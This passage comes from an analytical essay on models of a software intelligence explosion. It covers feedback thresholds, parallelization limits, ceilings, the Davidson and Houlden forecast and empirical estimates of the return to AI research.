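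Removing the singularity can also leave growth almost as dramatic as before. In Bostrom's explosive case, with growth starting at 10% a year, intelligence becomes infinite at year 10. If improvements take effect once a year instead of continuously, intelligence at year 10 is about 6 times its starting level. It then reaches about 400 times that level at year 14, 16,000 times at year 15 and 26 million times at year 16.

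Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects explosive growth, if it happens, to be super-exponential for a while rather than singular. In his most plausible scenario, automation shortens each turn until it hits a minimum, and AI then improves by a constant percentage per turn. Growth changes from exponential at human speed to a much faster exponential at machine speed, which lasts until capability nears a ceiling. The constant percentage is an extra assumption. If each turn brings a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the yearly version of Bostrom's model, growth stays super-exponential even at the minimum generation time.

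Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later training on tasks that a computer can mark. This seems like a good idea because a trend in generation times would be easier to interpret than a trend in benchmark scores.

### Self-amplification with a delay

A model can also include the generation time as a delay in a continuous equation, so that today's research depends on the AI systems of some months ago. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* does this. He gives *r*, *σ*, *λ* and *β* meanings of his own, so different letters replace his symbols below:

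- *g* is the percentage by which research speeds up, after the delay, when AI's research ability improves by 1%.
- *h* is the percentage by which research slows down because the same 1% improvement has used up some of the easier gains.
- *T* is the delay.
- *N* = *g*/*h* is the *reproduction number*.

The gain *g* counts only what gets through the whole development process. If a 1% improvement could speed up research by 1.5%, but only 80% of that gets through review, integration and training, *g* is 1.2. With *h* equal to 1, *N* is also 1.2. The share that gets through does not depend only on how autonomous the AI is. A process that closely involves people may still use AI's contributions efficiently, and a fully autonomous AI researcher contributes nothing if its results keep failing review.

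When *N* is above 1, an improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, so the loop is self-amplifying. For fully automated research that follows Jones's equation, *g* is *λ* and *h* is *β*, so *N* is the return to research *r*. The delay does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast progress can accelerate, because the pace can rise by at most a factor of *N* per cycle.

Burtsev derives how fast a small head start grows, and the pace of progress follows the same rule. If *v* is the current growth rate of capability, the pace rises at a continuous rate *s* that satisfies

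*s* = *v* · (*g* · e<sup>−*sT*</sup> − *h*)

The table applies this to the example with *N* = 1.2. It starts with software efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, and gives the annual rate at which that pace rises.

| Current pace of progress | Six-month delay | One-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 13% | 18% |
| Ten times that growth rate | 35% | 165% |
| Upper limit | 44% | about 790% |

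A loop can therefore be self-amplifying well before anyone can detect it. At today's pace and with a six-month delay, the growth rate would rise by only 13% in a year. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ from one another by much more than that, so the change would be too small to detect. It would be easier to detect once progress was faster, but there would then be less time to respond.

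Fast progress also doesn't prove self-amplification, because hiring people and buying chips raises the pace *v* without changing *N* or *r*. If *N* is 0.8, a company's growth rate starts to fall again as soon as the company stops adding people and chips.

Burtsev illustrates this with two milestones on an assumed capability scale. Without feedback, AI reaches them after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback that never lifts *N* above 1, it takes 21 and 74 years, so the second milestone comes 22 years sooner even without self-amplification. With somewhat stronger feedback, *N* rises above 1 for a while and falls back before the first milestone, yet the milestones come after only 13 and 25 years. With the strongest feedback, they come after 4.5 and 5 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these dates are not forecasts.

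Burtsev would tell the cases apart by measuring whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. That requires data from several development cycles. Six-month cycles give only two observations a year, so a clear trend may take several years to appear. Until then, researchers may have to use indirect estimates of *g* and *h*.

### How many researchers can work at once

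A company that cannot shorten its development cycle could still try to make more progress in each cycle by running more AI researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that research can absorb only so many workers at one time. Twice as many factories can make twice as many robots, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

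The duplication parameter *λ* already reduces the value of extra researchers, but it sets no limit on what they can achieve together. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. Suppose this normally takes a year and *λ* is 0.5. By Jones's equation, about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. But they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times, and no number of engineers could fit all that into ten minutes.

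He gives two reasons why AI research is similar. The first is that experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument about machine learning in general, that more parallel computing is not enough for problems such as reasoning and decision making without more steps in sequence. Trammell's other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers need a million plans that don't repeat one another, and have to learn from each other's results.

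Trammell therefore adds a variable for *parallelization technology*, which is whatever allows more researchers to work usefully at once. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, and the amount that this technology can put to use. Three cases follow:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
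- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than research gets harder, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, growth is exponential. Automation may make it faster, but it does not keep accelerating.

Jones's equation can quantify these cases. In this example, AI does all the research, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, so the return to research is 2. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the supply of AI researchers, and effective effort has to rise 1.41-fold to keep the growth rate constant. The example also assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the initial supply of researchers equals the number that can work usefully at once.

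| Rise in usable researchers per doubling of efficiency | Each doubling time, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 1.62-fold | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1.41-fold | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2-fold | 18% longer | 23 years |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases. Even a return to research of 2, which would otherwise produce a singularity within three and a half years, leads to slowing growth if parallelization technology improves too slowly. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past data may contain little evidence of the parallelization limit, because it had not yet taken effect.

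The worry is older than this model. *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes a mailing-list message in which Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations on the grounds that coordinating ever more computers would cause "friction" losses. Solomonoff had argued the opposite in an afterthought to his 1985 essay. He expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to put their ideas into words.

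Trammell accepts part of that. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Automation could therefore bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but this would not by itself make that number keep growing. Identical copies also tend to have the same blind spots. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects future AI teams to be more varied, and notes that AI researchers may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Greater intelligence would speed up research without requiring more of them to work at once.

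Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, so Trammell proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents will mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The researchers would then improve the tools for coordinating the agents and measure how much that group size changes. Because every group starts from the same place and has the same time, the comparison separates the limits of parallel work from the rising difficulty of the problem.

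The experiment looks feasible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on two AI models made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on advanced chips. Agents on the better model cut the number of training steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Prime Intellect wanted to set records and did not compare groups of different sizes, so the result doesn't show where the limit is.

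Even a well-designed version would probably overstate how easily AI research can be divided among workers. A NanoGPT run is short, so agents can do many rounds of trial and error in a day. At a leading AI company, a full training run can take three months, and adding a thousand researchers would not produce its result any sooner.

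## Adding a ceiling and turning the equation into a forecast

A minimum generation time limits how fast AI can improve, but not the total improvement. If improvement has an end point, the model also needs a ceiling, and to forecast dates it needs a starting speed. The condition *r* > 1 determines whether growth accelerates, but it gives neither the ceiling nor the starting speed. Accelerating growth that starts slowly can take a century to matter, and growth that starts close to its ceiling may end after two or three doublings.

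### Crossing the threshold over a finite range

In this table AI does all the research, *λ* = 1, and the first doubling of the software level takes one year.

| Return to research *r* | Ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 40 doublings (a trillionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.5 years | 259 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1.1 | 7.7 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Early growth changes only gradually as *r* passes 1. There is no singularity with *r* = 0.99, and there is one after about 146 years with *r* = 1.01, but the first ten doublings take 10.3 years with *r* = 0.99 and 9.7 years with *r* = 1.01.

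The return matters more when there is more room to grow. Raising the return from 0.9 to 1.1 roughly halves the time for a thousandfold gain but cuts the time for a trillionfold gain by a factor of 17. These times are still proportional to the length of the first doubling.

### What could stop the growth

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, and some of them are much lower than others:

- *Training data.* AI systems may lack the information they need to learn some skills, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words.
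- *Algorithms.* Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same computing power.
- *Hardware.* Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *Resources.* One solar system supplies only so much energy and matter.
- *Intelligence itself.* A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict everything that happens in a chaotic system.

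An explosion could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI systems that started it. Ord warns against assuming it would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, since AI that stopped at a lower ceiling might be far from all-knowing.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate some of the ceilings. Chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow a gain of about three million times, and reversible computing might go further. AI could use perhaps 300,000 times as much energy as it does now by taking a larger share of electricity and capturing more sunlight on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would allow another factor of a billion.

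A loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips depends mainly on the ceiling for software, which is also the hardest ceiling to estimate. The note's estimate is about 13 factors of ten. It rests on the assumption that a future model will need 10<sup>29</sup> training operations, compared with about 10<sup>24</sup> for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would save five factors of ten, and improving on it might save another 4 to 12, with a midpoint of 8. The range of 4 to 12 is a judgment about algorithms that don't exist yet, whereas Landauer's limit follows from physics.

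### How a damping term produces a plateau

To add a ceiling to a growth equation, a modeller can subtract a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. One way is to multiply the speed of progress by a factor that shrinks to zero:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) · (1 − *A*/*K*)

*K* is the ceiling. When *A* is a hundredth of *K*, progress runs at 99% of its undamped speed. At half of *K* it runs at 50%, and at *K* it stops. If *f*(*A*) is proportional to *A*, then *A* follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential at first.

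The same term also works for explosive growth. For example, it can add a ceiling of 1,000 to Bostrom's case, d*A*/d*t* = 0.1 *A*², in which *A* starts at 1 and would otherwise reach infinity at year 10.

| Level of *A* | Year reached without a ceiling | Year reached with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| 500 | 9.98 | 10.05 |
| 900 | 9.99 | 10.08 |
| Infinity | 10 | never |

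The ceiling removes the singularity, but *A* still rises from 10 to 900 in just over a year. Someone watching the early part of the curve could not tell whether there was a ceiling or where it was.

This damping takes effect only near the ceiling. If research instead gets steadily harder from the start, a modeller can lower *r* by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and growth slows for the other five-sixths. If it starts at 4, growth accelerates for three-quarters of the way. So to make a forecast, the modeller has to choose both the ceiling's height and how research gets harder on the way there, and there is hardly any evidence for the second choice.

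### The simulation by Davidson and Houlden

The most developed forecast of this kind is by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the process to check that it is safe. At each step the software level doubles, and a formula gives the length of the next doubling:

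next doubling time = current doubling time × 2<sup>*w*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

Here *w* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when AI does 1% more thinking with the same chips, and *r* is the return to that thinking alone. The formula follows from Jones's equation, with *w* in place of *λ*. *r* falls by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
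|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room to grow, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra thinking *w* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For the *initial speed-up*, they imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed about this case typically answered that overall AI progress would be five times as fast, which Davidson and Houlden convert to ten times for software alone. When the same people estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. Two other methods gave 15 and 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easier improvements.

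For *r*, they took a measurement of 1.4 from image-recognition software and adjusted it five times, first raising it to 4 and then lowering it to 1.2. Their range simply runs from a third of that final figure to three times it. Their middle value for *w* is the product of two assumed numbers, and they say they know of no good evidence for one of them, the duplication parameter.

The *room to grow* has two parts. They assumed a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, ten times smaller than in the earlier note, which leaves 2 to 6 factors of ten between AI and human learning. They then listed seven ways to improve on human learning and gave a range for each:

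| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
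| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000 and the high ends to about 10<sup>14</sup>. Davidson and Houlden thought the high figure was extreme and worried they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10<sup>10</sup>. Together the two parts come to 6 to 16 factors of ten. Since effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, they treat each factor of ten as one year of progress.

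In a run with the middle values, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings. Full automation cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Over the next five months the pace rises by another third, and then *r* falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of progress, most of it from the initial jump in speed and little from the later acceleration.

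The full forecast is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats this calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. For the room to grow, every value in the range is equally likely. For the other three inputs, every doubling is equally likely, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Happens within one year | Happens within four months |
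|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. For scale, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. They also estimate a roughly 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario.

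### Where the percentages come from

The simulation is simple enough that Lukas Finnveden could explain most of its results without a computer, in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. If *r* stays at 1, making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, because software supplied only half of the earlier progress. The middle guesses are a little higher than these values, at 8 for the initial speed-up and 1.2 for *r*, so the chance of making three years of progress in one comes out a little above half.

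Ten years of progress in one year requires *r* to be above 1 and the ceiling to be more than ten years of progress away. Each condition holds in about 60% of draws, and both hold in about a third. The gradual fall in *r* reduces the chance further, to 18%. When Finnveden removed the ceiling, the chance rose to about 60%. When *r* stayed constant until software hit the ceiling, it was 33%. Assuming an abrupt slowdown instead of a gradual one therefore nearly doubles the probability, but the ranges for the four inputs don't account for this choice.

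Davidson agreed with this analysis and added a reason to think the model is too aggressive. Even if *r* starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 factors of ten away, he thinks *r* could well fall below 1 after only a few factors of ten. The model's straight-line decline keeps *r* above 1 for more than 11 factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models changed the results by a percentage point or two. In the other variant, AI's contribution grew gradually over five years instead of arriving at once. Because this variant starts earlier, they raised the middle value of *r* to 1.7 and the middle distance to the ceiling to 14 years. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose only slightly, to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They conclude that their main conclusion holds, which is fair for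 the first figure but less fair for the second, especially as Davidson wrote in the discussion that this variant is probably the best version of the model.

One of the paper's conclusions comes directly from an assumption, and the simulation adds no support for it. Davidson and Houlden say that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as before unless AI research undergoes a major paradigm shift. No run could have produced 30 years of progress, because the ceiling is never more than 16 years of progress away in the main simulation, or more than 19 in the gradual variant. Davidson and Houlden do explain their reasoning, which is that such a gain would need 30 factors of ten.

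### The dispute over its precision

One commenter objected that the model seemed "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Known physical limits give little reason to put the gain from a better learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times rather than 300 times or 3 million. The commenter mainly worried that the formal presentation would lead casual readers to overestimate the evidence, since many of the inputs were guesses and some came from asking five people.

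Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. He conceded much of the point about the ceiling. He had asked various people how large the gains beyond the brain might be, then had others review the answers. The range for a better learning algorithm was in effect a range for "all other possible improvements". He agreed that this range was especially ungrounded and that the overall range should probably have been wider. He removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and added a warning near the top that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence the results.

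Davidson disagreed that the ceiling estimate contained no evidence. Ten years of progress means ten successive tenfold gains in efficiency, which is more than machine learning has achieved so far, and that is some reason to doubt that *r* would stay above 1 for so long. Another commenter suggested that an openly vague guess would be better than an elaborate calculation from poor inputs. Davidson defended the simulation, answering that the code helped him understand his own assumptions and let other people change them and see what happened.

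Finnveden criticised the ceiling, pointing out that the high ends of the seven ranges multiply to 10<sup>14</sup>, not the 10<sup>12</sup> in the original version. He did not find even 10<sup>14</sup> extreme. Davidson reran the simulation with a high end of 10<sup>16</sup> instead of 10<sup>10</sup>. The chance of three years' progress within one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

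This rerun largely settles the dispute. The critic is right that the more dramatic figure depends heavily on a ceiling that nobody knows how to estimate. The figure for three years in one holds up because most runs get that far well before the ceiling matters, though its dependence on the initial speed-up and on *r* is still a weakness.

### Reporting a forecast honestly

A modeller who publishes a forecast like this should give a range of outcomes, rounded to match the quality of the inputs. Davidson and Houlden, for example, round 57% to "about 60%". To show readers which input to argue about, the modeller also has to move each input across its range while keeping the others at their middle values, and state what each range is based on. The table gives the results for this model. Its last column shows how many years of progress, at the recent rate, happen in the first year after full automation.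 That figure is 4.4 when every input is at its middle value.

| Input and range | Basis | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, 2 to 32 | Small surveys and simple formulas, then judgment | 1.1 to 6.7 years |
| Return to research, 0.4 to 3.6 | One measurement, then five adjustments | 1.0 to 11 years |
| Room to grow, 6 to 16 years | Mostly judgment | 3.4 to 5.2 years |
| Effect of extra thinking, 0.15 to 0.6 | Judgment | 4.3 to 4.5 years |

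Better evidence on *r* or the initial speed-up would improve this forecast most, while *w* hardly affects it. At the lowest value of *r*, the first year brings no more AI progress than a year did before automation, even though progress starts out eight times as fast.

Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when two inputs change together. The room to grow looks unimportant in the table because, at the middle value of *r*, progress slows long before software reaches the ceiling. But at *r* = 3.6, software reaches or nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 years raises the first year's progress from 6 years to almost 16. A modeller should therefore also test the inputs in pairs, at least where one determines whether another affects the result.

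The modeller should also list the assumptions that stay the same in every run. Davidson and Houlden always assume that *r* falls in a straight line, that thinking and computing power combine with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Random draws from the four ranges cannot reveal an error in any of these assumptions. Davidson estimated in the discussion that growth in the supply of chips would add 6 to 12 months of progress to the first year. A lower elasticity could change the forecast more. At 0.71, the same increase in AI labour would make research at most 5.7 times as fast, which is less than the middle guess for the initial speed-up.

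Finally, the share of runs with some outcome is a probability only for someone who accepts both the ranges and the fixed assumptions. Tadepalli declined to call his 49% a probability for this reason. Davidson and Houlden present theirs as their best guess, which is reasonable as long as readers know it is a guess. More runs would make the percentages more stable but no better supported by evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence and argues that earlier empirical work relied on flawed data and models.

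## Estimating the parameters from data

The return to research *r* affects the forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* more than any other input, but nobody can observe it directly. Researchers infer it from how fast some kind of software improved in the past and how fast the effort to improve it grew.

### Reading *r* from two growth rates

Write *g*<sub>A</sub> for the growth rate of software efficiency and *g*<sub>R</sub> for the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, *g*<sub>A</sub> itself changes at the rate

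*s* = *λ* · *g*<sub>R</sub> − *β* · *g*<sub>A</sub>

When progress is steady, *s* is zero and *r* is the ratio *g*<sub>A</sub>/*g*<sub>R</sub>, as before. Both growth rates are continuous, so each is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If efficiency triples each year (*g*<sub>A</sub> = 1.10) while effort grows 2.5-fold (*g*<sub>R</sub> = 0.92), *r* is 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues note that this shortcut is exact only when progress is steady. Otherwise the true value is

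*r* = (*g*<sub>A</sub>/*g*<sub>R</sub>) / (1 − *s*/(*λ* · *g*<sub>R</sub>))

So the shortcut underestimates *r* when progress is speeding up and overestimates it when progress is slowing down. The error is larger when *λ* is small. If the pace in the example above is rising by 10% a year, the true value of *r* is 1.35 when *λ* is 1, and 1.9 when *λ* is 0.3.

Computer chess shows how badly the shortcut can fail. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rating into software efficiency, counting about 100 Elo points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so the shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4, well above the threshold for an explosion. When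 they fitted the whole equation to 255 data points, they got *λ* = 0.39, *β* = 0.48 and *r* = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on *r*.

The fitted values explain the gap. With testing growing at 23% a year, an *r* of 0.83 can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so the equation implies that its progress had to slow. But because *λ* is small, the slowdown takes a long time. Once growth is near the sustainable rate, the remaining difference between the two takes almost eight years to halve, and the dataset covers only eleven years.

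A normal approximation gives the better estimate a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12, which spans the threshold. Volunteers may also test more when the program seems to be improving, in which case the progress partly causes the effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none.

The chess data at least show that effort matters, but for the US economy from 1948 to 2014, the same method could not rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 yearly observations gave about as much information as three would for telling *λ* and *β* apart. Economists have other reasons to believe that research matters.

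### Estimates from other kinds of software

Most fields lack a record as detailed as Stockfish's. Often the only figure available is an average rate of improvement over a decade or two. For four such fields, Erdil and colleagues began with a deliberately wide range for *r*, from 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using that average. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject.

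| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (trials needed to learn a task), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

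The logic solvers have the highest return, although they improved much more slowly than computer vision. The published figures imply that the number of people working on them grew by about 9% a year, compared with roughly 90% in computer vision. The return, *r*, measures progress relative to the growth in effort, so it can be high even when progress is slow.

Later estimates cover much the same range. In a table of published values, Tadepalli lists 1 to 4 for Eth and Davidson (2025), who compared doubling times in several fields with growth in research inputs. For Ho and Whitfill (2025), he lists 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. His own central estimate of 1.07 is at the bottom of the language-model range.

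Counting these as separate confirmations would be a mistake. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* says that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates from Epoch AI researchers. Ho also worked on both the chess study and the language-model estimate.

The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and it is the only AI estimate whose whole range lies above 1. I expect it is also the least stable, because nobody knows which research to count.

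Language models use important ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a wiring pattern that came from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count in a young field also grows quickly because it starts from almost nothing. A broader count would grow more slowly and give a higher *r*.

### How fast software has really improved

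The other half of the ratio is just as uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability has been falling. The central estimates include threefold, sixfold and 16-fold a year, and their error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The collection's author has a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

One method is to pick a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has used to reach it. With only a handful of models, the resulting estimates can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240 million-fold in a year.

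The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. One such model wrongly assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date, and a critic calculated that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model's estimate. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is a problem for both methods. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. Counting only the small model's training gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but leaves out the computing power used to train the large model.

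Many estimates of *r* for language models use the threefold figure. An Epoch AI article says that using tenfold instead should raise these estimates several-fold, but under the shortcut formula they only about double, because *r* depends on logarithms. The article also argues that part of the measured progress came from training larger models, which would bring *r* back down, and its author came to think a software explosion was less likely.

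### Counting computing power as research effort

Staff is the easiest input to count, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most from its budget will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it buys. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If companies misjudge how useful each input is, the shares will reflect their mistaken beliefs instead of the true elasticities.

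The figures they collect allow a rough calculation. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose computing power makes up the other two-thirds, staff grows 2.5-fold and efficiency threefold:

- With staff alone, *r* = 1.10/0.92 = 1.2.
- With both inputs, effort grows at ⅓ × 0.92 + ⅔ × 1.19 = 1.10, so *r* = 1.0.

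That change is modest. Holding the stock of chips fixed makes a larger one, because AI researchers can then multiply only the thinking, which has a third of the weight. If thinking and computing combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the effective return is a third of 1.0, or 0.33. The 1.89 for language models would likewise fall to 0.63. The full return would have to exceed 3 for software alone to sustain an acceleration.

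Whether this cut is right depends on the dispute, discussed earlier, over whether better software reduces the compute needed for useful experiments. If it does, the full return applies. If not, the cut applies, and almost every estimate in this literature falls below 1.

The computing power used to run AI researchers is a third input. If it averaged even 5% of research spending, the 100-fold rise in OpenAI's use of AI for in-house coding would have made total effort there grow about a third faster over those six months. Such a jump also violates the shortcut's assumption of steady growth, so the shortcut becomes least reliable just as the feedback loop starts to matter.

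### One index point for 15% more research

Cunningham and colleagues get their threshold, 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in three steps.

1. Across many models, 1% more effective compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. Gaining one point from software alone therefore takes about 15% better algorithms.
2. They set the return to research at 1. Algorithms that are 15% better then call for 15% more research effort to keep progress at the same percentage rate.
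3. So if one point of capability adds more than 15% to research effort, each gain more than pays for the next, and progress accelerates.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with software engineering. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over the same range.

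The threshold is only as useful as our estimate of the return to research. In the table, research effort triples every year, and the speed of software progress varies across Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

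The reported 9% would already be enough at tenfold progress. The first step is also weak because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more computing power does, which is false if the best algorithms work only at large scale.

The 9% is probably too high for this purpose. Survey respondents may have exaggerated, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling its productivity raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point, which is below every threshold in the table. The survey also appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points come from a different model.

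However, averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 17% per point, or about 6% after the adjustment for labour. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Their rough estimate that one index point is worth 16% to 35% more AI workers leads to a similar answer. For that increase to raise research effort by 15%, AI workers would have to account for at least half of all research spending. At the low end of the estimate, the increase would fall slightly short even if they accounted for all of it. They think the real share is still low. Claims of a self-sustaining loop are therefore hard to reconcile with how companies spend their money, unless the return to research is well above 1.

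### Measuring the effect on researchers

A controlled experiment should be better evidence than a survey. In early 2025, METR ran one that let experienced open-source developers use AI only on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

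METR thinks the new figures are a poor estimate of the real effect. Some developers did not want to work without AI, and some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, including one who finished none of them. The people who benefit most from AI are therefore the most likely to be missing from the comparison. Time is also hard to record when developers use agents, because they work on something else while an agent runs.

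Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgment. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, about their use of AI between February and April 2026. It asked both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more *value* they produced. The two can differ a lot because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but if she wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI, the added value may be much smaller than the speedup suggests.

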